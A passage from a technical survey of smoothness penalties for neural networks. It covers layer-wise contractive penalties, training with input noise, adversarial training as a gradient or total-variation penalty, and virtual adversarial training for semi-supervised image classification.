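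Like the bound from the layers' spectral norms, however, the sum can be large even when the whole network is smooth, so the penalty constrains more than it needs to. For example, if the first layer passes on two pixels unchanged and the second outputs their difference, brightening both pixels equally has no effect on the output. The layer-wise penalty still includes the first layer's sensitivity to that change. A contractive autoencoder has a reconstruction term in every layer that counteracts the penalty in the directions in which the data vary. Here only the classification loss at the top does so. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that the sum limits the network's capacity and does not guarantee the best solution to the original problem.

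Penalising the sum is also a weak way to reduce the slope of the whole network. If ten layers with one unit each have equal slopes that multiply to 100, the squared slopes add up to 25.1. Reducing the total slope to 10 lowers this sum only to 15.8, while the squared slope of the whole network falls from 10,000 to 100.

The results were modest. The table gives test errors in per cent and the average size of the perturbations that fooled four MNIST networks.

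| Network | Error, ordinary | Error, contractive | Perturbation, ordinary | Perturbation, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The attack still succeeded on every image and needed changes only 8% to 27% larger. For the 200-unit network, adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training did nearly as well, with the same error of 2.0% and a perturbation of 0.099. These figures come from one early attack, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since.

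Layer-wise penalties returned in 2026, mainly as a way to improve accuracy. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, averages over the layers the quantity

Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)²‖Wᵢ‖²,

where φ′(zᵢ) is the slope of the activation function at unit i and Wᵢ is the unit's weight vector. This is the contractive autoencoder's formula with any activation function in place of the sigmoid. For ReLU units, whose slope is 0 or 1, it is weight decay applied only to the units that are active on the current input.

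Martnishn compared five regularisers and an unregularised baseline, using four activation functions on eight datasets of images, text, tables and heart signals, with five random starts per combination (960 runs). Average accuracy was 76.70% with DREG, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation, 76.37% with weight decay, 76.36% with a squared penalty on the loss gradient, and 76.27% with no regulariser. DREG's gain over no regulariser is statistically significant, but its leads over dropout and spectral normalisation are not. Its lead over weight decay (p = 0.031) would not be significant after correcting for five comparisons.

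Dropout beat spectral normalisation on average, even though it is not a layer-wise method in Martnishn's sense. This counts against Martnishn's argument that layer-wise methods stand apart from the rest. DREG's largest advantage, 1.29 points over the mean of the other methods, came on 3,500 MNIST images with 40% of the labels corrupted. The advantage was below 0.1 points on the largest datasets, but Martnishn used one λ throughout and grants that a poorly fitted λ could explain some of this pattern. All the networks had two or three hidden layers and no skip connections, so the suggestion that DREG would help transformers is untested. Martnishn also did not test DREG against adversarial examples.

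## Training on perturbed inputs as a smoothness penalty

Training on slightly altered copies of each input, with the label unchanged, can make a network smooth without an explicit penalty, because the loss rises wherever the output changes sharply near a training point. For small alterations, this approximately amounts to penalising derivatives. Random noise gives a penalty on the squared norm of the gradient, while the most harmful alteration gives a penalty on the norm itself.

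### Random noise and the squared gradient

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the penalty for random noise. Take a network with one output f(x), a target t and the squared error (f(x) − t)². Training adds a fresh random vector ξ to the input each time, with independent components of mean zero and variance σ². To second order,

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ,

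where H is the Hessian of f. Subtracting t, squaring, and keeping terms up to second order in ξ gives

(f − t)² + 2(f − t)∇f·ξ + (∇f·ξ)² + (f − t)ξᵀHξ.

Averaged over the noise, the second term vanishes because ξ has mean zero. In the last two terms, the product ξᵢξⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. This leaves

(f(x) − t)² + σ²[‖∇f(x)‖² + (f(x) − t) tr H(x)].

(Bishop's published formula has an extra factor of ½ in front of the curvature term, but his conclusion does not depend on it.)

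The first term in the brackets is the squared gradient, so its average over the data is the Dirichlet energy. The curvature term can have either sign. For example, f(x) = x² has slope 2 and second derivative 2 at x = 1. If the target is 1, the bracket equals 4 and noise raises the error. If the target is 5, it equals 4 − 4 × 2 = −4, and noise with σ = 0.1 lowers the average error from 16 to 15.96. In *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn that the curvature term may encourage very high curvature if predictions are too high or too low on average.

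Bishop argues that the curvature term drops out at the minimum. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, squared error is lowest when f(x) equals m(x), the average target at x. Small noise moves the best f away from m by order σ². The curvature term, averaged over the targets at x, is σ²(f − m) tr H, so it is of order σ⁴. This holds even if individual targets are far from f(x), because the averaged term depends only on their mean. Bishop concludes that training with noise and training with the squared-gradient penalty lead to the same network.

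This conclusion is too strong, because a term can be negligible at the minimum and still change where the minimum is. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the targets are sin x, and the model is a sin x. With noise of variance 0.1, the best a is e^(−0.05), or 0.951. With the squared-gradient penalty, the objective is proportional to (a − 1)² + 0.1a², and the best a is 0.909. The penalty therefore shrinks the function almost twice as much as the noise does. At a = 0.951, the curvature term is only about 5% as large as the gradient term, but its derivative with respect to a is about half as large as the gradient term's and has the opposite sign.

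The equivalence is exact for a linear model, which has no curvature, so noise of any size adds σ² times the squared length of the weight vector to the expected loss. It also holds in a useful sense for a network that can fit every training target exactly in many ways. These fits all have zero residuals, so the curvature term is zero, and training with very weak noise favours the fit with the smallest squared gradient at the training points.

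For other losses, the average increase is σ²/2 times the trace of the loss's own Hessian. With two classes, cross-entropy and a logit z, this equals

(σ²/2)[p(1 − p)‖∇z‖² + (p − y) tr H_z],

where p is the predicted probability of class 1, y is the label (0 or 1) and H_z is the Hessian of the logit. The first term fades as the network becomes confident, but much more slowly than double backpropagation does. If the logit has slope 20 and the probability of the correct class rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the squared gradient of the loss falls by a factor of 250,000. The noise term falls by a factor of 250, and the loss itself by about 700. Noise therefore keeps its influence on examples that the network already fits well.

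### Large noise, kinks and sampling

The expansion is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the network's slope changes. For the toy classifier with logit 10x, noise with σ = 0.1 at x = 0 raises the average loss by 0.113, close to the predicted 0.125. With σ = 1, the increase is 3.4, well below the predicted 12.5. In high dimensions, noise that looks weak in each pixel can move an image far from its original position. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each colour value moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 5.5.

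The expansion fails near a kink, even for weak noise. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs max(0, x) and the target equals its noiseless output. With σ = 0.1, the formula predicts no increase in error at x = −0.01, where the slope is 0, and an increase of σ² = 0.01 at x = 0.01. The true increases are 0.0043 and 0.0050. The noise averages over both sides of the kink, so its effect changes gradually as x crosses zero, whereas an explicit penalty jumps. Like the finite step of Finlay and Oberman, the noise also gives the bias a training signal that the exact gradient penalty lacks.

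Another description of training with noise holds even when the noise is strong. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) shows that the network effectively learns the convolution of the target function with the noise density, which is the target averaged over nearby inputs. In the circle example, averaging sin x over the noise gives exactly 0.951 sin x. Bungert and colleagues similarly treat random perturbation as ordinary training on a blurred data distribution. They point out that the change in error need not be positive, so noise is not always a penalty in the strict sense.

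Sampling also lengthens training, because each step uses one noisy copy of an input rather than the average over all of them. Reed and colleagues note that training needs many more presentations to average out the noise. In a second report from 1995, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop recommended explicit regularisation rather than added noise for most practical applications.

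### Noise inside an explicit penalty

Rifai and colleagues combined the two. They leave the error term on clean inputs and evaluate only the Jacobian penalty at a noisy input:

(f(x) − y)² + λ‖J(x + ξ)‖²_F.

Expanding the penalty gives λ‖J(x)‖²_F plus a term proportional to λσ²‖H(x)‖²_F. The second term penalises curvature and is never negative, unlike the curvature term from ordinary noise. It also allows λ and σ to control slope and curvature separately, without requiring second derivatives to be computed. With noise on the inputs alone, a squared-Hessian term appears only at order σ⁴. However, the expansion of the noisy penalty also contains a product of first and third derivatives at the same order as the Hessian term. This product can be positive or negative, and Rifai and colleagues leave it in the remainder.

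The idea was tested on images of digits with small tanh networks. The table gives the test errors in per cent. The second column is for images in which every pixel is either black or white.

| Training | MNIST | MNIST, two-valued pixels | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.82 | 2.01 | 5.74 |
| Weight decay | 1.66 | 2.20 | 5.60 |
| Noise | 1.33 | 1.70 | 4.85 |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31 | 1.65 | 4.85 |
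| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19 | 1.51 | 4.60 |

Noise and the explicit penalty gave almost the same errors, as Bishop's analysis suggests. Combining them gave lower errors on all three datasets, though on USPS the combination correctly classified only about five more images than either method alone. ReLU networks seemed to benefit less from the added noise than from the penalty alone, which surprised Rifai and colleagues. The kinks in the ReLU function may be part of the reason, since a ReLU network's Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the expansion has no curvature term there.

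### The worst perturbation and the unsquared gradient

Adversarial training replaces each input with the one that raises the loss most within a distance ε. As the first section explained, a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε can raise the loss, to first order, by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖⋆.

The penalty is therefore ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ for maximum-norm attacks and ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ for Euclidean ones. The maximum-norm attack is a single step along the signs of the gradient's entries. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method.

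With random noise, the first-order term averages to zero because upward and downward changes cancel, and the squared gradient appears only at second order. An adversary always chooses changes that raise the loss, so the first-order term survives. In the first section's example of a gradient with 3,072 equal entries, a maximum-norm attack raised the loss by 0.96. Moving each colour value by the same amount, but up or down at random, typically raises or lowers the loss by only about 0.017.

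This penalty uses the gradient norm without squaring it. Its average over the training set is the total variation of the loss, as Finlay and colleagues point out. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation squares the norm, and so penalises the Dirichlet energy instead. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless calls the unsquared Euclidean penalty double backpropagation.

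Adversarial training is also closely related to the finite-difference method from the earlier section. If d is the attack direction, the unsquared difference quotient with step ε is (ℓ(x + εd) − ℓ(x))/ε. Adding ε times this quotient to ℓ(x) gives exactly ℓ(x + εd), the loss in one-step adversarial training. Training on the attacked input therefore applies the gradient penalty without backpropagating through a backward pass.

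Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how well the first-order argument describes trained networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with L1 and L2 gradient penalties, with one-step attacks in the corresponding norms, and with seven steps of projected gradient descent, each at a range of strengths. A penalty and its matching attack gave almost identical gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. The seven-step method reached the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the other methods. But the attacks used to measure vulnerability changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the common limit of 8/255. A first-order approximation should be accurate for changes that small, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the argument holds for larger attacks.

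Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, used the sign step purely as a regulariser and trained only on attacked inputs. Because the step uses only the signs of the gradient, the input moves by the full ε even when the gradient is tiny, and learning from perturbed inputs continues as the loss approaches zero. On MNIST, a network with two layers of 800 ReLU units had an error of 0.78%, compared with 1.40% for the same architecture with ordinary training in earlier work. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced a convolutional network's error from 14.50% to 13.62% when the images were whitened to remove correlations between pixels, but increased it from 15.65% to 17.09% when they were simply rescaled.

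### Vulnerability and the number of pixels

The L1 penalty may explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider one output unit connected directly to d pixels. Standard initialisation gives its weights a variance of 1/d, which keeps the output at a reasonable size for any d. A typical weight has size 1/√d, so the sum of the d absolute values grows like d × 1/√d = √d. A maximum-norm attack of fixed size therefore changes the output by an amount proportional to √d. This change is seven times as large for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, as for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to d because they did not account for the weights shrinking as d increases.

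For Euclidean attacks, the gradient's length does not depend on d. But if the typical change per pixel stays the same, the perturbation's length grows like √d, so the result is the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this scaling for a wide class of ReLU networks with dense and convolutional layers, whatever their architecture. The proof covers randomly initialised networks and assumes, among other things, that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs independently of the weights.

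To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. The average L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

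Other researchers had blamed the data instead. In 2018 and 2019, Justin Gilmer, Ali Shafahi and their colleagues showed that robust classification becomes harder in high dimensions if the data spread out across all the dimensions, for example on concentric spheres. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replied that images do not spread out like this. Neighbouring pixels become more correlated as resolution increases, so extra pixels should make classification easier.

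A classifier for the enlarged images could average the copies of each pixel and apply a robust small-image classifier to the result, and a maximum-norm attack would gain nothing from the extra pixels. The added vulnerability must therefore come from the trained network. This does not refute the results about spheres, which concern a different kind of data, and copied pixels only roughly approximate real high-resolution photographs. Both causes could operate in practice.

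The same experiments showed a weakness of penalties applied at training points. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and this gap widened in proportion to √d. Away from the training data, gradients seemed to return towards their large values at initialisation.

### Total variation over a finite distance

The first-order penalty depends only on the gradient at each training point. Suppose a classifier's output u is 1 at a point with label 1 but drops to 0 on a very narrow ramp 0.005 away. The gradient at the point is zero, yet an attack of size 0.01 succeeds. Bungert and colleagues replace the gradient with the actual change in u within distance ε, which leads to the nonlocal total variation. For a binary classifier with output u between 0 and 1, it is 1/ε times the average over the data of

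- the largest value of u within distance ε of x, minus u(x), if the label is 0;
- u(x) minus the smallest value of u within distance ε of x, if the label is 1.

The penalty counts only harmful changes. At the point beside the ramp, the change is 1, so its contribution is 1/ε = 100. If u is smooth, then as ε shrinks to zero, each contribution approaches the dual norm of ∇u(x), and the penalty approaches the ordinary total variation weighted by data density.

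For the loss |u − y|, adversarial training equals ordinary training plus exactly ε times this quantity, for every ε. The proof treats the two labels separately. If the label is 0, the loss is u(x), and the worst nearby loss is the largest nearby value of u. If the label is 1, the loss is 1 − u(x), and the worst nearby loss is 1 minus the smallest nearby value of u. Subtracting the ordinary loss from the worst nearby loss gives the two expressions above. When u takes only the values 0 and 1, |u − y| is the 0–1 loss, which counts errors, and the nonlocal total variation becomes the perimeter of the decision region described in the first section.

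With cross-entropy, the adversarial loss minus the ordinary loss is a variation of the logarithms of the probabilities, which Bungert and colleagues find harder to interpret. With |u − y|, the problem is convex in u, and thresholding an optimal u gives an optimal binary classifier. This lets them prove that an optimal robust classifier exists under mild conditions. For Euclidean attacks, at least one optimal robust classifier has a boundary without corners, even if the best classifier for unperturbed data has a ragged boundary. These results concern all possible classifiers, and training a network by gradient descent may not produce an optimal one.

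If ε is too large, the best robust classifier may be useless. If one class has a single point at −1 and the other has a single point at 1, a decision boundary at 0 withstands every attack of size less than 1. When ε exceeds 1, some inputs are within ε of both points, and an attack on one of the points succeeds whichever label those inputs get. Every classifier then has an adversarial error of at least ½, and a constant classifier achieves exactly ½.

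Random perturbations can also produce a total variation penalty if an adversary may reject them. In another model that Bungert and colleagues analyse, the adversary receives a random nearby point and uses it only if it raises the loss. Draws that would lower the loss no longer cancel those that raise it, so the penalty is again unsquared. The adversary does not need to search for the worst direction.

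There can be many Bayes classifiers, meaning classifiers with the lowest possible error, because any labelling is equally good where the two classes are equally likely. Bungert and Stinson (2022) show in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that, under certain conditions, adversarial training converges to one of these as ε shrinks to zero, and that its boundary has the smallest perimeter, weighted by the density of the data.

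### Sparse gradients

In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues extended this result to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units trained on finite data. Their objective is the ordinary loss plus ε times the nonlocal total variation plus λ times weight decay. They let the number of examples and hidden units grow while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate. The theorem says that, along a subsequence, the best networks converge to a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

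∫ ‖∇f(x)‖⋆ p(x) dx + α[f].

Here p is the data density, α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f] is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network, possibly infinitely wide, that computes f. For maximum-norm attacks, the first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient. For a linear classifier with weights w, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, and the L1 term tends to set weights exactly to zero. In a nonlinear network, the L1 term favours gradients that have few nonzero entries and are zero at many inputs.

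The theorem assumes that each class has a continuous density, that data occur with positive density everywhere in the domain, and that some function with finite [f] attains the lowest expected loss. Real photographs probably violate the second assumption. The theorem also requires that ε not shrink too quickly. If ε = n^(−1/3) for n examples, which is permitted, and there are as many hidden units as examples, then (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) must approach zero. It is about 5.9 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and still about 3 for a billion examples. It is smaller if ε shrinks more slowly, but the result is still best read as describing which solutions adversarial training is biased towards, not as predicting how a particular network will behave. The objective also differs from standard adversarial training when the loss is cross-entropy, though the two gave very similar results in Lunk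 and colleagues' experiments.

They also measured gradients in much deeper networks trained with standard adversarial training. In 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, larger training attacks led to gradients with smaller L1 norms and more entries below fixed thresholds. Even weak attacks that barely affected clean accuracy had this effect. Fifty-layer networks trained on ImageNet behaved the same way.

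Counting small entries does not by itself show sparsity, because dividing a whole gradient by ten also pushes more entries below a threshold. The Hoyer measure avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. It also rose with maximum-norm training but not with Euclidean adversarial training or weight decay, which is better evidence that the L1 penalty is responsible. This result is hard to reconcile with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found the same proportion between average L1 and L2 norms for all their training methods. Their networks were smaller and may have been trained against weaker attacks, which might explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this.

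Sparse gradients matter to people who use saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. The simplest kind plots the input gradient of the predicted class's logit. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made these maps sparser and more stable under Gaussian noise added to the image. However, it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. A high value means that the map changes a lot while the logits barely change. The table gives results for simple gradient maps. The Gini index is higher when fewer pixels carry most of the gradient. Fashion-MNIST consists of small clothing images, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

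| Dataset | Gini index, ordinary | Gini index, adversarial | Output instability, ordinary | Output instability, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 |

Some of the increase may come from the measure itself. Adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive, so the same change in the map counts as more instability relative to a smaller change in the output. There is also reason to expect real instability. In a single-layer model, Bhusal and colleagues bound the change in the map by the size of the activation function's second derivative. A penalty on the gradient's norm limits how steep the function is, but only indirectly limits how quickly its slope changes. Bhusal and colleagues reduced the instability by blurring the features after the network's first block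 during adversarial training. Output instability fell to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.77 on ImageNette with little change in sparsity, but on CIFAR-10 it fell only from 2.55 to 2.54.

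## Virtual adversarial training

Adversarial training needs a correct label for every image, because it looks for the small change to the image that most raises the loss on that label. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) instead looks for the small change that most alters the network's own prediction, and trains the network to alter it less. VAT can therefore learn from unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and extended it in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

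### A smoothness penalty without labels

VAT measures a change in the prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the classes,

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The divergence is zero if p and q are equal and positive otherwise. It is 0.226 from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) and 0.311 in the opposite direction, so the order matters. If p puts all its probability on the correct class, the divergence is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

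The VAT loss at an input x is

V(x) = the largest value of KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)) over all r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε,

where p(x) is the network's predicted distribution. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus α times the average of V over all images, labelled and unlabelled. The network's current prediction takes the place of the label, which is why Miyato and colleagues call the method "virtual". If that prediction is wrong, V still rewards the network for giving the same wrong answer nearby, and only the labelled images can correct it.

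V depends only on the predictions, so describing the same function with different parameters leaves it unchanged, which is not true of weight decay.

Unlabelled images affect the classifier because V is large wherever the decision boundary passes within ε of one of them. A boundary through the middle of a dense cluster is close to many images, so it adds a lot to the penalty. The boundary therefore tends to move into a gap between clusters, and a few labelled images in each cluster determine the class of the rest. Miyato and colleagues demonstrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in the plane. Early in training, the classifier gave different labels to points in the same cluster, but the penalty later pushed the boundary out of the clusters.

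### The direction that changes the prediction most

For the ordinary loss, the input gradient Jᵀ(p − y) immediately gives a harmful direction. In the VAT loss, the network's own prediction replaces y, and the gradient of the divergence with respect to r is

J(x + r)ᵀ(p(x + r) − p(x)),

where J is the Jacobian of the logits. At r = 0 the bracket is zero. This has to be so, because the divergence is at its minimum there. The search for the worst direction therefore has to use second derivatives:

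KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian of the divergence with respect to r at r = 0.

To find H, suppose the logits change by a vector u. Writing out the softmax gives

KL = log Σₖ pₖ exp(uₖ) − Σₖ pₖuₖ.

The derivative of this with respect to uₖ is qₖ − pₖ, where q is the new prediction, and it is zero at u = 0. Differentiating again gives the derivative of the softmax, which at u = 0 is the Fisher matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. For small u, the divergence is therefore about ½uᵀFu. Substituting u ≈ Jr gives ½rᵀJᵀFJr, so

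H = JᵀFJ.

The curvature of the logits does not appear in H, because the chain rule multiplies it by the first derivative q − p, which is zero. The formula therefore also works for ReLU networks. Their logits have no curvature away from the kinks, but the softmax still makes H nonzero.

With two classes, H has one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the logit gap. This matches the approximation Miyato and colleagues gave for logistic regression in 2015. To second order, the VAT penalty therefore shrinks as predictions become more confident, at the same rate as the gradient term from random noise and more slowly than a penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities.

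However, VAT uses the second-order expansion only to choose r, then computes the actual divergence at x + r. Suppose p = 0.999, the slope is 20 and ε = 0.5. The boundary is 0.35 away, so the perturbation crosses it. The expansion gives a penalty of 0.05, but the actual divergence is 3.13, so a penalty on derivatives at x would largely miss this boundary.

#### Power iteration

Among vectors of length ε, rᵀHr is largest when r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, and the time needed to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input dimensions. VAT uses power iteration instead. It starts from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replaces it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication scales the part of d along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the part with the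 largest eigenvalue comes to dominate.

Computing Hd does not require forming H. The gradient of the divergence with respect to r is zero at r = 0, so at r = ξd, for a small number ξ, it is approximately ξHd. One backward pass computes this gradient, and the rescaling removes the factor ξ.

Consider a classifier with two inputs and three logits, 4x₁, 4x₂ and 0. At x = (0.173, 0) the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and H has rows (4, −2) and (−2, 3). The largest eigenvalue of H is 5.56. If d starts as (1, 0), dᵀHd is 4. One power iteration changes d to (0.89, −0.45) and raises dᵀHd to 5.40, and a second raises it to 5.55.

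The expansion has the same value at r and −r, so the random start determines the sign of d. But the actual divergence differs slightly between the two. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.0264 for r = εd and 0.0272 for r = −εd after the first iteration.

### One training step

With one power iteration, the penalty for an image x takes four steps:

1. Compute the prediction p(x) and store it as a constant.
2. Draw a random unit vector d and compute the gradient of KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)) with respect to r at r = ξd. Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶.
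3. Rescale this gradient to length ε to get r. (Their pseudocode leaves out the factor ε, though their formula includes it.)
4. Compute KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)) and backpropagate it to the weights, treating both p(x) and r as constants.

With K iterations, the second step runs K times, each time starting from the latest direction. Training then needs K + 2 backward passes: K to find r, one for the penalty and one for the labelled loss. By Etmann's count, a network of 50 layers with K = 1 needs 298 applications of a layer's linear map, compared with 99 for ordinary training and 199 for double backpropagation. The ratio is higher when VAT uses a larger batch than the labelled loss does, as in the semi-supervised MNIST experiments, where VAT used 256 images and the labelled loss used 64.

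The perturbation r depends on the weights, but VAT treats it as constant when computing the gradient. As in Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty, this makes no difference to first order if r is exactly the worst perturbation, but it could matter if r is approximate. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues found that the derivative of r was volatile and that including it prevented effective regularisation.

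They also found that freezing p(x) gave better accuracy on new data. With p(x) frozen, the penalty can only move the prediction at x + r towards the one at x, not the reverse. For small perturbations, freezing affects single steps much more than their average. One example is a two-class model with logit wx, where w = 2, x = 1 and the perturbations are 0.1 and −0.1. The derivatives of the divergence with respect to w are 0.0214 and −0.0204 with p(x) frozen, and 0.0004 and 0.0006 without freezing. Both pairs average 0.0005, and the random start makes the two signs equally likely. Freezing makes the gradient noisier in this example, so the better accuracy must have some other cause.

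### Results on image benchmarks

Miyato and colleagues tested whether the choice of direction matters by comparing VAT with random perturbation training (RPT), which has the same loss but uses a random r of length ε. RPT is VAT with K = 0. The table shows both methods' test errors in per cent. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers. For the last four rows, the experiments used the remaining training images as unlabelled data.

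| Dataset | Labelled images | No smoothness penalty | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | – | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |

VAT had a lower error than RPT in every row, and the gap was by far the largest with 100 labelled digits. In that setting, VAT's error also depended much less on the random start and the choice of labelled images. The standard deviation between runs was 0.03 points for VAT and 1.30 for RPT.

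With all 60,000 MNIST labels, adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations had an error of 0.71%. VAT did better by only about seven test images, but it didn't use the labels to choose its perturbations. Other methods had lower errors on MNIST. Ladder networks, which also learn to reconstruct the signals inside a noisy network, reached 0.57% with all the labels, and a method based on generative adversarial networks reached 0.93% with 100 labels. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the best earlier result without data augmentation was an error of 16.55%.

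A larger network reduced VAT's CIFAR-10 error to 14.18%. Adding a term that penalises the entropy of the predictions, and so favours confident ones, reduced it further to 13.15%. This term complements VAT, which alone does not penalise predictions that stay uncertain over a wide region.

### Why random perturbations do worse

Miyato and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between RPT and VAT. First, VAT's gradients vary less, because power iteration finds roughly the same direction at each step, whereas RPT smooths the network in a completely different direction each time. Second, the two methods have different objectives. To second order, VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, while RPT penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the number of inputs.

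They tested the first explanation on MNIST, where the relative noise in RPT's gradient was up to three times that in VAT's. Averaging the gradients for nine random perturbations at each step should remove a threefold difference. Even with this averaging and a tuned α, RPT did worse than VAT with α = 1, so noise cannot explain the whole gap.

As the first section explained, a random perturbation lies mostly outside the few directions that affect the logits. The rows of F sum to zero, so with ten classes H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. To second order, RPT's average penalty on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, is therefore at least 87 times weaker than VAT's at the same ε. The best α for RPT was 7, too small to offset this difference, although the experiment used ε = 2, where the second-order estimate may be inaccurate.

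In the 2015 paper, Miyato and colleagues had seen the effect on toy data. They placed 16 training points on two curves in the plane, then embedded the plane in a 100-dimensional space. On average, only 2% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in that plane. RPT produced a sensible boundary when the curves were crescents but not when they were circles. Of the six methods they compared, only VAT and adversarial training produced sensible boundaries for both.

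### Perturbation size and number of iterations

For small ε, the VAT term in the objective is about ½αε² times the average largest eigenvalue of H, so doubling ε has the same effect as multiplying α by four. Miyato and colleagues therefore kept α at 1 and tuned only ε. This equivalence does not hold for large ε, because a larger ε also makes the network smooth further from each image.

On CIFAR-10, the values of ε that gave the highest validation accuracy were so large that the perturbations almost destroyed the images. Even larger values made the results worse, which Miyato and colleagues attribute to smoothing the network over unnatural images. The best ε is thus far too large for a penalty on derivatives to approximate VAT well.

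Using more than one power iteration did not reduce the error. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 14.18% with K = 1 iteration, 14.19% with K = 2 and 14.25% with K = 4. The divergence that the search found rose sharply from K = 0 to K = 1 and then levelled off. Miyato and colleagues conclude that the largest eigenvalue must be much larger than the second, but warn that this may not hold for other data or models.

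The small number of nonzero eigenvalues may also explain why the first iteration gives most of the gain. Suppose one eigenvalue is 4, eight are 1 and the other 3,063 are zero. For a random unit vector d, dᵀHd averages 0.004. If d starts with equal components along the nine eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, one iteration raises this to 3.0 and a second to 3.9, compared with a maximum of 4. The first multiplication by H gives most of the increase because it removes the directions that do not affect the prediction. If the nine nonzero eigenvalues were equal, one iteration would give the maximum.

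Miyato and colleagues also found that VAT made a CIFAR-10 classifier much less likely to misclassify images with perturbations of length about 1. The perturbations came from VAT's own search, so this is a weak test of robustness. TRADES, a later defence against adversarial examples, uses a similar divergence penalty.

### The assumption about class boundaries

VAT benefits from unlabelled data only if the true class boundaries run through regions with few images. Suppose the data lie evenly on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, but the true class changes at 0.5. With one labelled point at 0.2 and another at 2.5, a boundary at 1.5 fits both labels and makes V very small for any ε below 0.5. But it misclassifies every point between 0.5 and 1, which is a quarter of the data. More unlabelled data would not correct this. The same could happen with portraits that cluster by lighting if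 the task is to sort them by age.

There may be no single ε that suits the data, even when the classes are separate. Suzuki and Sato (2020) illustrate this in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* with two interlocking crescents, each with 10 labelled and 30 unlabelled points. If neighbouring points of one class are more than 2ε apart, the regions that VAT smooths around them do not overlap, and a boundary can pass between them with little penalty. VAT's boundary cut through a crescent when ε was small. With a larger ε, the perturbations crossed from one crescent into the other, and VAT could not make the predictions consistent.

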